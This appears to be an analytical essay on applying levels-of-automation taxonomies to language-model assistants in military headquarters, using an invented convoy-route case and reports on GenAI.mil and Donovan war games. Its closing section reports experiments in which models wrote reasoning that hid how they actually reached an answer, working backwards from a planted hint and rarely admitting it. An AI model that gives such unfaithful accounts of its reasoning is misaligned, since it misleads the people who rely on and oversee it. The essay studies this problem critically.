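# Levels-of-automation taxonomies applied to language-model staff assistants

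## Staff work, language-model assistants and the idea of levels of automation

A levels-of-automation taxonomy classifies how a person and a machine share a task. Human factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, drew up the best-known ones for equipment such as undersea vehicles, aircraft cockpits and air traffic control. The two dominant taxonomies are the ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 and the four-stage model that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The scale ranks machines by authority, from level one, where the human does everything, to level ten, where the computer acts and ignores the human. The model assigns separate levels of automation to acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding and acting.

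Military headquarters now use language models, which neither scheme was designed for. An officer types a question and gets back a single piece of prose containing a summary of events, a judgment about them, a recommendation and often a draft order. Whether the old taxonomies can classify such a tool depends partly on how headquarters work and partly on what the tool does when it answers.

### What a military staff does

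The commander of a large unit cannot read every report or work out every timetable, so a staff does this work. Its members gather reports from subordinate units, assess what the reports mean for the operation, prepare alternative plans, which the US Army calls courses of action, and turn the commander's choice into written orders. Each staff section also keeps a running estimate, a continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as intended and whether the section can support the next one.

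The formal procedure is the military decision-making process, which the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) divides into seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, comparison, approval, and the production of orders. During course of action analysis, the staff war-games each plan against what the enemy might do. The Army has since moved the procedure into a dedicated planning manual, introduced to its planners in the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

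In a war the steps overlap and repeat. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) describes how an Army division should plan in large-scale combat operations (LSCO). One cell of the staff controls the current fight, a second prepares the next one, and a third, the plans cell, works on whatever comes after that. The plans cell has nine authorized posts and the second cell has five, in a division headquarters that may have more than 580. Harrell estimates that a plans cell with enough people can go through all the steps in about two days. It then gives the second cell a day-by-day schedule to refine into blocks of two or four hours.

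Harrell also reports that Army observers at division exercises typically see staffs develop a course of action and go straight to targeting without war-gaming. Other staffs try to develop and analyze a plan in one meeting, which he says fails because the analysis needs a finished plan. He wants the cells to hand plans over face to face, because officers new to a plan ask questions that those who wrote it have stopped asking after days on the same problem. Some of the checking therefore happens because the steps are separate. An assistant that produces the output of several steps in one reply removes that separation, and the staff has to restore the checks some other way.

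### Language-model assistants

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. A staff assistant is a language-model tool that helps headquarters officers read reports, compare options and draft plans and orders. Its prose is equally fluent whether the content is right or wrong. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), an infantry corporal described drafting his company's standard procedures with an assistant. He praised the result but warned that users must check the facts in the output.

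A prompt is everything the user gives the model to work from, including pasted documents. Its wording matters enough that some instructors control it closely. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a war game in which organizers supplied prompts they had already validated and templates that forced the answers into a fixed form, such as a table of battle damage. The students first had two hours of training in writing prompts and overriding the machine.

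In retrieval, the software searches a chosen set of documents before the model answers and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The set can be large. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office moved a search tool covering more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto its main assistant platform (CDAO, 2026). The kind of error to expect also depends on which documents are chosen. One defense official complained to DefenseScoop that at launch the platform drew by default on stored copies of web pages. Users could turn this off, but the official doubted that the average user would know to look for the setting.

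A tool call is model output that the surrounding software treats as an instruction, such as to run a calculation, query a database or send a message. The software then passes the result back to the model as text. An agent is a language model that can take actions through software tools as well as write answers, often many actions in a row. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, use "agentic staff processing" to mean that machines make staff decisions on their own in pursuit of an objective. In everyday use, "agent" has a looser meaning. Pentagon officials say their workforce has built hundreds of thousands of agents but do not say what these agents do, and some may do little more than repeat a saved prompt.

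### The systems in use

GenAI.mil is the assistant most American officers will have encountered. The Department of Defense, which also calls itself the Department of War, launched it on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as the only model. CDAO's launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), lists conversation, retrieval and grounding in Google Search among the platform's functions and gives its security grade as Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. By May 2026 users could also upload files, run longer "deep research" searches and return to old conversations, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).

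OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined the Pentagon's generative AI portal on August 31, 2026. Anthropic's Claude had also been on the original list. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, attributes its absence to a contract dispute in which the company wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. Grok for Government has selectable reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks." ChatGPT Mil has chat, files, projects and customized versions of the chatbot, and the Department of War lists planning and logistics among the unclassified work it supports. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, notes that users can now get second and third opinions on the same question.

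GenAI.mil grew quickly, passing one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports a conference speech on September 22, 2026, in which James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. Mazol also said that frontier models would go onto the department's secret and top-secret networks. A conflicting figure appeared two days later in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), which attributes to a top official a weekly count higher than Mazol's count of everyone who had ever used the platform. Mazol's number may have been old, or the two officials may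 have counted different things. By either figure, more than half the department has tried the platform.

These counts show how widely the assistants have spread, but very little about how much planning they do. The early uses that service members described to DefenseScoop were mostly clerical (award packages, emails, performance reviews), but they included writing orders. In November 2026, the office that runs much of this work was renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission and programs have not changed.

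Other systems aim directly at the planning steps. COA-GPT (Course of Action Generative Pre-trained Transformer) is an experimental platform from the Army Research Laboratory. Soldiers tried it at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from July 17 to 29, 2026. Users can draw their intent on a shared map, and the software generates courses of action for them to compare. The laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) gives the aim as shortening planning from days or hours to seconds. The laboratory published that account while the experiment was still running, and it contains no results.

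Commercial claims are bolder. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI advertises AI agents that cut planning time by 36 percent and cites work at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe under a Pentagon project called Thunderforge. The figure is the vendor's own and measures the speed of planning, not the quality of the plans.

The US Army War College used Scale AI's assistant Donovan in a week-long, secret-level war game in late May 2025, and the organizers found three deficits. First, the assistant could not reliably calculate. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) recount in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that when players asked for movement times, it guessed an answer from its data. Second, it had no real grasp of geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. Third, it did not retain earlier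 rounds of work unless users managed its memory.

These deficits are best read as the record of one installation. At a second War College game, in July 2025, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 and has long since replaced. An agent that can pass distances and speeds to a calculator or a route-planning program doesn't need to guess a march time, and Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology has advanced. However, an officer's assistant may be well behind the best models on the market, because an installation can lag behind the technology. Wilcox and Pfaff explain that the program that paid for Donovan's licenses had no authority to pay for further development, so nobody fixed the faults that the game had exposed.

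### Why engineers grade automation

Automating part of a job changes the work left for the person. A pilot who switches on the autopilot stops steering and starts monitoring, but must still be able to take the controls at short notice, with less recent practice and perhaps a weaker sense of what the aircraft has been doing. Engineers grade automation by more than the share of tasks the machine performs because they want to predict how the remaining human work will change and where the person will start to make mistakes.

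The same thing happens in headquarters. Wilcox and Pfaff cite the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where AI allowed a targeting process to run with far fewer people than during the invasion of Iraq. They argue that the Army cannot make such a reduction without changing how the remaining people think and how it organizes them. They also recall Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. If officers come to understand a situation by working out the plan, they lose some of that understanding when a machine saves them the labor by giving them a finished one. How much they lose is an empirical question that the Army has only begun to study. The Army Research Laboratory lists among its future topics the effect of generative AI on the responsibilities of planning staffs and the new skills planners will need.

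Four terms from human factors research describe how automation can affect the person using it. Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and mental capacity. Situation awareness is what a person perceives and understands about a situation and what they expect to happen next. Complacency is checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of one's own search and judgment, which can lead a person to follow wrong advice or miss a problem the machine did not flag.

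Researchers also distinguish routine performance from failure performance. Routine performance is how well the human and machine do together while the automation works, and failure performance is how well the human does when the automation is wrong or stops. A design can improve one and worsen the other, so time saved while the automation works doesn't show how well the human will do when it fails.

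The War College's second game, on July 18, 2025, included a small example of automation bias. One team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it. The members saw the flaw about half an hour into play, and even then one deferred to the assistant, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

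An exercise earlier that month offers only weak evidence of the other half of the definition, in which people miss a problem because the machine doesn't flag it. Students were drafting American policy after a Chinese cyberattack, and neither their proposals nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. But the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it faded from the news, which suggests that these students would have missed it without any assistant. Donovan failed to correct the omission but probably didn't cause it. Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call the evidence from both events anecdotal. It shows that automation bias can occur among officers using a language model, but not how often.

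### The convoy case

The convoy case is an invented example, small enough to take apart sentence by sentence. A captain in a division's logistics section comes on shift before dawn. Twelve reports have arrived overnight from engineers, military police, a drone unit, the weather section and neighboring brigades. Tomorrow a supply convoy with fuel and ammunition has to reach a forward brigade, and three roads lead there: Routes A, B and C. She pastes all twelve reports into a staff assistant and asks which of the three routes the convoy should take. A few seconds later she has this answer:

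1. An engineer patrol reported at 0210 that the bridge on Route A is damaged.
2. The bridge probably cannot carry loaded fuel trucks tomorrow.
3. Route B is 18 kilometers longer than Route A but has no reported obstacles, while Route C is shorter than Route B but crosses an area where two units reported drone attacks.
4. Route B therefore exposes the convoy to the least risk of delay or loss.
5. The convoy should take Route B and leave at 0500.
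6. A draft movement order for Route B follows.

The order itself appears below the sixth sentence. It is half a page long, follows the Army's format, includes a start time, an order of march and checkpoints, and needs only a signature.

The captain asked for a route but also received a departure time and an order. She can check the first sentence in a minute by finding the patrol's report. The second is harder to check, because the patrol described cracks in the bridge but gave no load limit. The third is accurate but could mislead her, because "no reported obstacles" means only that none of the twelve reports covers Route B. The fourth depends on weighing a late convoy against an attacked one, and she never told the assistant how to do that.

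Of the Army's seven steps, the answer includes some mission analysis, a comparison of courses of action and a finished order, but no war-gaming. The commander, or an officer the commander has authorized to release convoys, must still approve the order, and a busy officer could do so in the time it takes to read half a page.

In the basic version of the case, the assistant can only write. The order stays on the captain's screen until she copies it into a message and sends it. If the same model were connected to the headquarters' messaging system through a tool call, it could send the order to the transport company itself, with or without her approval.

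## The ten-level scale and where a conversational answer falls on it

The ten-level scale grades who has the authority to act. A convoy order can have the same wording whether it waits on the captain's screen or the assistant sends it by itself, but only in the second case does the assistant have the authority to start the convoy.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
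| 1 | Gives no help | Finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Lays out every available option | Chooses among all of them and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a short list | Chooses from the short list and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the human agrees | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the human objects within a set time | Objects in time, or lets it happen |
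| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the human asks | Has to know to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Learns whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Nothing |

The steps differ in kind. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the human sees, levels 5 and 6 in what the human must do to permit or stop the action, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the human hears about it later.

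### The table of 1978

The scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control vehicles and mechanical arms to search underwater or recover objects. They did not think anyone could yet build a machine to do this work alone. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that the levels were a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine.

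The original table runs to three pages, with the human's functions in one column, the computer's in another, and arrows between them. The functions are requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. At level 1, the human gets the options, selects one and starts the action. At higher levels, an arrow runs from a request in the human column to the computer function that answers it, so the table also shows where one depends on the other. A footnote allows for other combinations.

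The short list that most people know has no columns or arrows. Authors usually take it from the 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, but the same ten lines appear in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), which credits them to an earlier report from the same project.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the 1978 table showed both the human and the computer at work, while the short list describes only the computer. The wording of level 6 also changed, from requiring the computer to inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it" to giving the human "a restricted time to veto." The newer wording no longer ties the interval to what the operator needs and leaves it to the designer. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the 1978 table did not include "stop" among its functions, although level 6 makes no sense without it.

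### One decision with a list of options

The title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step." The scale therefore requires one decision and a set of options that somebody can list. An air traffic controller with two aircraft on converging paths faces roughly this kind of decision. The controller can turn one aircraft or change its altitude or speed, and a computer can offer all, some or one of these options. The captain's choice among three roads also qualifies, since the convoy can take only one.

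A low number on the scale does not show that the staff still does most of the thinking, because the scale does not measure how much work the machine does. Johnson and colleagues separate two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, which is how far a machine can do a task without help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. The assistant in the basic convoy case is highly self-sufficient, because it read twelve reports and wrote an order without help. It has no self-directedness, because it did nothing until the captain typed a question and can do nothing further with the order.

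### Coding the convoy answer

We can trace the route decision through the six sentences, and then through three versions of the case where the assistant has access to the messaging system.

| Part of the answer | Effect on the decision | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report of bridge damage | Supplies a fact and offers no option | None |
| 2. Bridge probably cannot carry the trucks | Removes Route A in effect | 3 |
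| 3. Comparison of Routes B and C | Leaves two routes to weigh | 3 |
| 4. Route B carries the least risk | Ranks one route first | Between 3 and 4 |
| 5. Take Route B at 0500 | Recommends one route and one time | 4 |
| 6. Draft order, which the captain must send | Puts the recommendation into usable form | 4 |
| Order goes out when the captain approves | Makes her consent the trigger | 5 |
| Order goes out unless the captain cancels it | Makes her silence the trigger | 6 |
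| Order goes out and the captain gets a notice | Leaves her to react | 7 |

The draft order stays at level 4, however finished it looks, because the assistant cannot carry it out. But the difference between levels 4 and 5 can be small. The National Research Council noted that at levels 2 to 4 a controller might carry out the computer's advice by hand, such as by speaking a clearance to the pilot, or relay it over a data link with a single input. In its account, the manual option disappears only at the higher levels. On that reading, an assistant with a "send" button under the captain's draft is at level 4 if she can also send the order herself and at level 5 if the button is the only way to send it, though an officer pressing the button would not notice the difference.

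### Where the coding breaks down

A single rating for the whole answer would be 4, the highest level it reaches, but it would not show how differently the answer treated the route and the departure time. The captain could see three routes narrowed to two and then one, but the only departure time she saw was 0500. The draft order also adds an order of march and a set of checkpoints without showing her the alternatives, and her one signature covers all of these choices.

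The number of decisions in the answer depends on how finely the analyst divides it. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. The convoy order is one level 4 recommendation if the analyst treats it as a single decision, and perhaps a dozen if each line counts separately, though the captain asked for only one. The 1978 table does not cover the other eleven or so, because in it the human requests options before the computer gets them.

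The level can also change with the next prompt. If the captain types "list the routes with the case for and against each," the assistant drops to level 2 or 3. If she asks only for a summary of the overnight reports, it is at level 1 because it gives no direct help with the route decision. A level therefore describes one turn of the conversation, not the product, and a policy that calls the product "a level 4 assistant" describes only one way of using it. The war-game organizers gave students validated prompts and fixed answer templates, which also kept the level constant.

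Aviation has long used automation that changes its behavior during use. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG, an American working group that reviewed accidents, incidents and observations of airline crews, found mode selection errors in 27 percent of the accidents it examined. A mode is a setting that determines what the autoflight system does, such as hold a path or a speed. Airlines told the group that modes commonly changed without a direct command from the pilot. Calling out and cross-checking the modes did not fully protect crews, and those who avoided problems had worked out beforehand what a selection would lead to.

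The comparison is imperfect because a mode is not a level of authority, but the captain had something like an uncommanded mode change when she asked for a route and received an order. Unlike a cockpit display, which shows pilots the current mode, a chat window doesn't show that the assistant has moved from comparing options to choosing one. It is also harder for her than for a pilot to anticipate the change, since a small difference in her wording can change the form of the answer.

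Level 2 has a different problem because it requires a complete set of options, and for most staff questions nobody can confirm that a set is complete. The captain can check on a map that no road is missing. But if she asks how to get fuel and ammunition to the brigade, the possibilities include splitting the convoy, waiting a day for the engineers to repair the bridge, and sending lighter loads across it. An assistant could list five sensible methods and leave out a sixth that an experienced transport officer would have thought of first, and the list would still look complete.

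Level 2 may not always leave more power with the human than level 4. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party can filter the options and the other has no independent way to learn what they are. An officer who gets what appears to be a full list may not realize that the machine has already ruled something out, whereas an officer who gets one recommendation knows that it has made a choice. In the convoy case, the captain was protected because she named the three routes herself, and she would have lost that protection by asking a more open question.

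The last difficulty is classifying what the assistant does before it answers. An assistant with retrieval may run several searches, use some of the passages it finds and drop the rest. It may tell the captain what it searched for and dropped if she asks, but otherwise she may never find out. The assistant is at level 4 for the route, but for the searches it behaves as it would at level 8, acting first and reporting only on request. GenAI.mil's default use of stored web pages was just as easy to miss. Asking is also a weaker safeguard with a language model than with the machines of 1978, because the model's account of its searches is itself generated text, and the captain can check it only against a log kept by the surrounding software.

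Such disclosure matters even when a machine only advises. In December 2005, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248 overran the runway at Chicago Midway. The crew had calculated the landing distance on an onboard laptop that had no control over the aircraft, and according to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG, they were not fully aware of the assumptions behind the calculation. After the accident, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that airlines make such devices display their critical assumptions automatically and clearly. On the scale, that change moves the reporting of assumptions from level 8 to level 7 without changing the pilots' authority over the landing. The same change would suit the convoy answer, which depends on an unstated judgment about how a late convoy compares with an attacked one.

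### Grading an agent's permission to act

The scale works much better when applied to what an agent may do. Sending the movement order is a single step with two options, to send it or not. Levels 5, 6 and 7 describe three different installations, which an inspector could tell apart by testing them.

The same model can write the same draft order at levels 5, 6 and 7, which differ only in when the system is permitted to send it. Suppose the captain is called away to a half-hour briefing just as the draft appears. At level 5, the system doesn't send the order until she approves it, so the convoy may start late. At level 6, with a ten-minute limit for her to veto it, the system sends the order to the transport company before anyone has read it. At level 7, the system has already sent the order by the time she sees the notice, and she has to decide whether to countermand it while the drivers are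 loading.

Permission is also more stable than the level of an answer. If the software between the model and the messaging system enforces the approval step, no wording in a prompt can remove it. Instructing the model to ask before sending is much weaker, because the model might not comply. When software enforces approval, the setting is a property of the installation, which the scale requires and a chat window cannot provide. Newer autonomy levels for agents are based on the same distinction between acting with and without consent.

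One agent can hold several permissions at once. It might query a database of road conditions at level 8, since nobody needs a report of every query, and send movement orders at level 5. The National Research Council proposed limiting automation in air traffic control to lower levels where the consequences of a decision are less certain. Handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable results, but a pilot may be unable to follow an instruction or may follow it incorrectly. A movement order is much more like an instruction to a pilot, because the drivers may find a road that none of the twelve reports described.

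Even at level 5, the scale describes only authority. A human must approve the order, but she need not examine it. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG found that cockpit systems had become so reliable that crews saw little benefit in laborious cross-checking, and that inadequate checks seldom led to harm in flight. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion" and was changing its training to encourage more suspicion. If the assistant's first fifty orders are sound, the captain has the same reason to skim the next one. An agent that takes many actions in a row makes this worse because it can request approvals faster than anyone can consider them carefully.

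### What airlines and drillers found

Several airlines began with policies that defined levels of automation for the whole cockpit as a simple hierarchy, according to a passage from the working group's 2013 report quoted at length in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Experience in training and in flight convinced several of these airlines that the hierarchy did not exist, so they rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination of features suited the situation.

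The reason was that pilots can switch on a cockpit's automated systems separately. An autopilot steers the aircraft, a flight director shows the pilot what steering is needed, an autothrottle manages engine power and a flight management system computes the route. A pilot who steers by hand with the autothrottle on has different help from one who uses the autopilot and sets the power by hand, but neither obviously has more automation.

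Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, repeats the finding and adds experience from the Federal Aviation Administration, where he works. Specialists there may have to examine hundreds of functions and subfunctions to approve an aircraft design. He writes that they do not use automation categories for this because the categories hide details they need. His example is the six levels that the engineering society SAE defined for cars. Speed control, steering and the response to obstacles each have a normal and a backup mode. Adding whether the system judges the driving conditions doubles the count from 6 to 12, and separating decisions from actions doubles it again to 24. The driver or the car can handle each of these, and the standard reduces all the combinations to six levels. Level 1 covers speed control or steering, and Level 2 covers both.

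Jamieson and Skraaning describe a September 2014 workshop on drilling automation at which Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, went through the ten-level scale and a later list by Mica Endsley and David Kaber. A technical group on drilling automation had been reviewing the idea of levels at its previous five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody did. When Jamieson asked him to confirm this, Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

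The airline case is stronger evidence than the drilling case. The airlines had put levels into practice and changed their policies because of what happened, while the drilling verdict is based on one question to one audience and comes from two researchers who were arguing for giving up levels altogether. The airline finding is about ranking cockpit settings and does not single out the ten levels. The point about ranking still applies to headquarters, because a staff assistant is also a bundle of separate features. Officers can use it with or without retrieval, uploaded files, long research searches and, in some installations, tools that act. An assistant that searches 50,000 documents but cannot send a message is neither above nor below one that can send messages but sees only what the captain pastes in.

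### The defense of a coarse scale

Defenders of the scale can reply that these users applied it to a purpose its inventors never intended. The 1978 title limited it to one step. The National Research Council described its levels as qualitative and relative and "not intended to be dimensional, ordinal representations." Most defenders wouldn't go that far, since this rejects even a strict ranking. But the Council also printed "HIGH" at one end of the table and "LOW" at the other, so it is understandable that readers see a ranking.

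Sheridan has said much the same about his own scale. In 2000 he remarked that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected." Johnson and colleagues connect this remark with the scale's spread from single steps to whole systems. Canellas and Haga (2020), who criticize the use of levels for automated cars, cite him as explaining in 2018 that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation." He gave the American road safety regulator's categories as an example of levels that did not suit their context. In a journal debate summarized in EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he doubted that a science of dividing work between people and machines was achievable. He expected the design of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience, art, and trial and error.

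The defense answers the airlines and the drillers, who wanted to describe or design whole systems, but it also means that nobody can use the scale to rate a staff assistant as a product or to rank two assistants against each other. Johnson and colleagues would go further and replace levels with interdependence analysis, which lists what the human and the machine each need from the other at every step. That seems more than the evidence requires for the narrow case of sending an order. From level 5 to level 7, each step removes a chance to stop the convoy before it moves, so the ranking holds and an officer setting permissions can use it. Between levels 2 and 4, the ranking holds only if the officer knows the options from some other source.

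The National Research Council considered the ten levels best suited to selecting decisions and actions, and proposed a separate scale for the automation of information. The coding above therefore gives no level to the convoy answer's report of a damaged bridge, although a mistake in that report would undermine everything that follows it.

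## The four stages and whether one answer can be divided among them

Two years after the National Research Council proposed a separate scale for information, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided a whole task into four stages. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A designer who uses this model has to state which part of the work the machine takes over and how much of it.

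### The model of 2000

Information acquisition means sensing and recording data. An air traffic radar that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern automates this stage at a low level. At a moderate level, the machine organizes or highlights incoming data, as when electronic flight strips, the controller's records of individual flights, list aircraft in order of priority. Organizing and highlighting keep the raw data visible, but filtering, in which the machine shows the operator only selected items, may hide some of it. If the machine highlights the wrong aircraft, the controller can still see the others, but if it filters out the wrong one, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

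Information analysis covers working memory and inference. At a low level of automation, a cockpit display predicts the course of a nearby aircraft. At a higher level, the machine combines several variables into one value or picture. For example, one display for converging runways spares controllers from having to mentally project one aircraft's approach onto another's. The most complex examples in the paper are "information managers" that summarize data for the user to suit the context. The four-stage model therefore covered tasks like condensing twelve reports to fit a captain's question long before language models could do them.

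Decision selection means choosing among alternatives. Expert systems, for example, apply if-then rules to prescribe a choice, such as a route that takes a pilot around bad weather. Parasuraman and colleagues kept the ten-level scale for this stage. They separated it from analysis because a system that selects an action must make explicit or implicit assumptions about the costs and values of the possible outcomes.

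Action implementation means carrying out the choice, and automating it usually replaces the human's hand or voice. A photocopier that sorts and staples automates more of this stage than one that only copies. When an air traffic controller transfers an aircraft to the next sector with one key press, the controller makes the decision and the machine carries it out. The paper also put software "agents" in this stage, which are programs that follow what a user does on a computer and carry out some subtasks automatically.

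The first two stages make up information automation, and the third is decision automation. The analysis-decision boundary between them is the step from automation that assesses the situation to automation that selects the action.

A system's profile is its level of automation at each of the four stages. The American missile-defense system THAAD, one of the paper's examples, had fairly high automation of acquisition, analysis and decision but low automation of action, so a human kept control over carrying out the decision.

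The paper called its stages a "gross simplification" of how people process information and acknowledged that in most tasks they depend on each other and overlap in time. The stages were meant to give designers a usable structure, so the model still applies if an assistant can start analyzing facts while it is still collecting them. But the model requires that designers can set the level of one stage without changing what happens in the others.

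### The convoy answer by stage

| Part of the answer | What the assistant does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report of bridge damage | Picks one report out of twelve | Acquisition |
| 2. Bridge probably cannot carry the trucks | Infers a load limit from a description of cracks | Analysis |
| 3. Comparison of Routes B and C | Collects distances and reported attacks, and compares them | Acquisition and analysis |
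| 4. Route B carries the least risk | Weighs a late convoy against an attacked one | Analysis in form, decision in substance |
| 5. Take Route B at 0500 | Selects a route and a time | Decision |
| 6. Draft order | Writes the order, adding an order of march and checkpoints | Action or decision |

The first sentence is an example of filtering. The captain gathered the twelve reports herself and still has them, so she can go back to the raw data. But the answer mentions only a few of the reports and omits the weather section's. She cannot tell from the answer whether that report was irrelevant or the assistant overlooked it.

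The fourth sentence is the hardest to assign to a stage. It reads like an assessment, but it depends on an unstated weighing of delay against attack, which is part of a decision by the 2000 paper's criterion. If the forward brigade will run out of ammunition by noon, the shorter Route C might be better despite the drones. A headquarters that allowed assessments but banned recommendations would delete the fifth sentence and keep the fourth, along with the judgment that determined the recommendation.

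In the basic case, acquisition is partly automated, since the captain collected the reports and the assistant filtered them. Analysis is highly automated, the decision is at level 4 of the ten-level scale, and action is manual, if action means sending the order. This profile is close to THAAD's. In the assistant, however, one model wrote the whole reply, so the profile might describe the text but not any real division in the machine. A stage is separate in practice if somebody can switch it off, inspect it, and tell its errors apart from those of the other stages.

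### Switching a stage off

The captain can tell the assistant not to recommend anything, and the last two sentences will disappear. She can also ask for a route with no explanation. In a machine with separate stages, neither request would change the output of the remaining stages.

Asking a language model to show its analysis can change its decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models' choices between risky options when they gave no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a full mathematical one. For most of the conversational models, a one-sentence explanation moved the choices closer to those of a perfectly rational economic agent, but a full mathematical one often moved them further away again. An officer who asks for "just the answer" to save time may therefore get a different answer from the one she would have received with reasons.

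Removing the recommendation also doesn't return the whole decision to the human. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 278 people who read product reviews, AI summaries of reviews, or both in varying order. The summaries shifted their opinions of the products, negative ones more than positive ones, and participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The convoy answer could easily have the same effect on officers, although the experiment tested opinions of products rather than choices of route. Its first three sentences report damage on Route A, drones on Route C and nothing on Route B, so most readers would choose Route B before reaching the recommendation.

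The first and last stages are easier to isolate because separate software performs them. A search program can find and display passages without a language model commenting on them, and an installation can withhold the tool that sends messages. Analysis and decision are not separated in this way, and the boundary between them matters most for the four-stage model's predictions.

### Inspecting a stage

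A captain can check a stated fact more easily than an omission, which may result from a setting the captain has forgotten. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines assistants that store a user's preference for short answers and then, without telling the user, leave out information that matters to later decisions. In one test, a model playing a non-expert user made a plan from the assistant's reply, and a second model judged the plan. Plans were harmful or uninformed in 20 percent of cases in the comparison condition and 23 percent in one of the conditions with a stored preference. In the other stored-preference conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for the omissions than for any harm to decisions, and nobody has yet run this test with human readers.

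An assistant with retrieval can attach a source to each sentence, but these citations may not show what information it used at the acquisition stage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the document influenced the statement. A model may instead produce the statement from its training and then attach a document that happens to agree. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), Khan and Bhuyan found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not lower the rate. Khan and Bhuyan used only free computing resources, so the rate may be different for the much larger models in service. An unfaithful citation can still be useful to the captain, because the patrol's report supports the first sentence whether or not the model relied on it. It misleads her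 only when she is trying to trace where an error came from.

How an assistant weighs its sources is even less visible. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models evaluate sources and found that they responded to methodological language but not to whether the numbers were possible. Sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of sources with valid ones, whether or not the models reasoned at length first. An assistant might therefore give a well-formatted report with an absurd vehicle count as much weight as a sound one, and a reader could not tell this from the finished answer.

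### Whether the written analysis produced the recommendation

The captain can inspect the analysis only if the first four sentences led to the fifth. Many current models first write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in a separate passage that the user may not see, and then write the visible answer. Route B may already appear in that passage before the model writes the first sentence about the bridge, in which case the model wrote the visible analysis after it had made its choice.

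*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. Each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the account must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The bridge sentence would fail the first condition if the captain could reverse it and still get the same recommendation. The whole answer would fail the third if the assistant had chosen Route B because the captain wrote "we normally use B" in her prompt, but the answer didn't mention that reason.

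Experiments have produced failures of this kind. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but measurements of its internal processing showed it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. In related tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a planted answer about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

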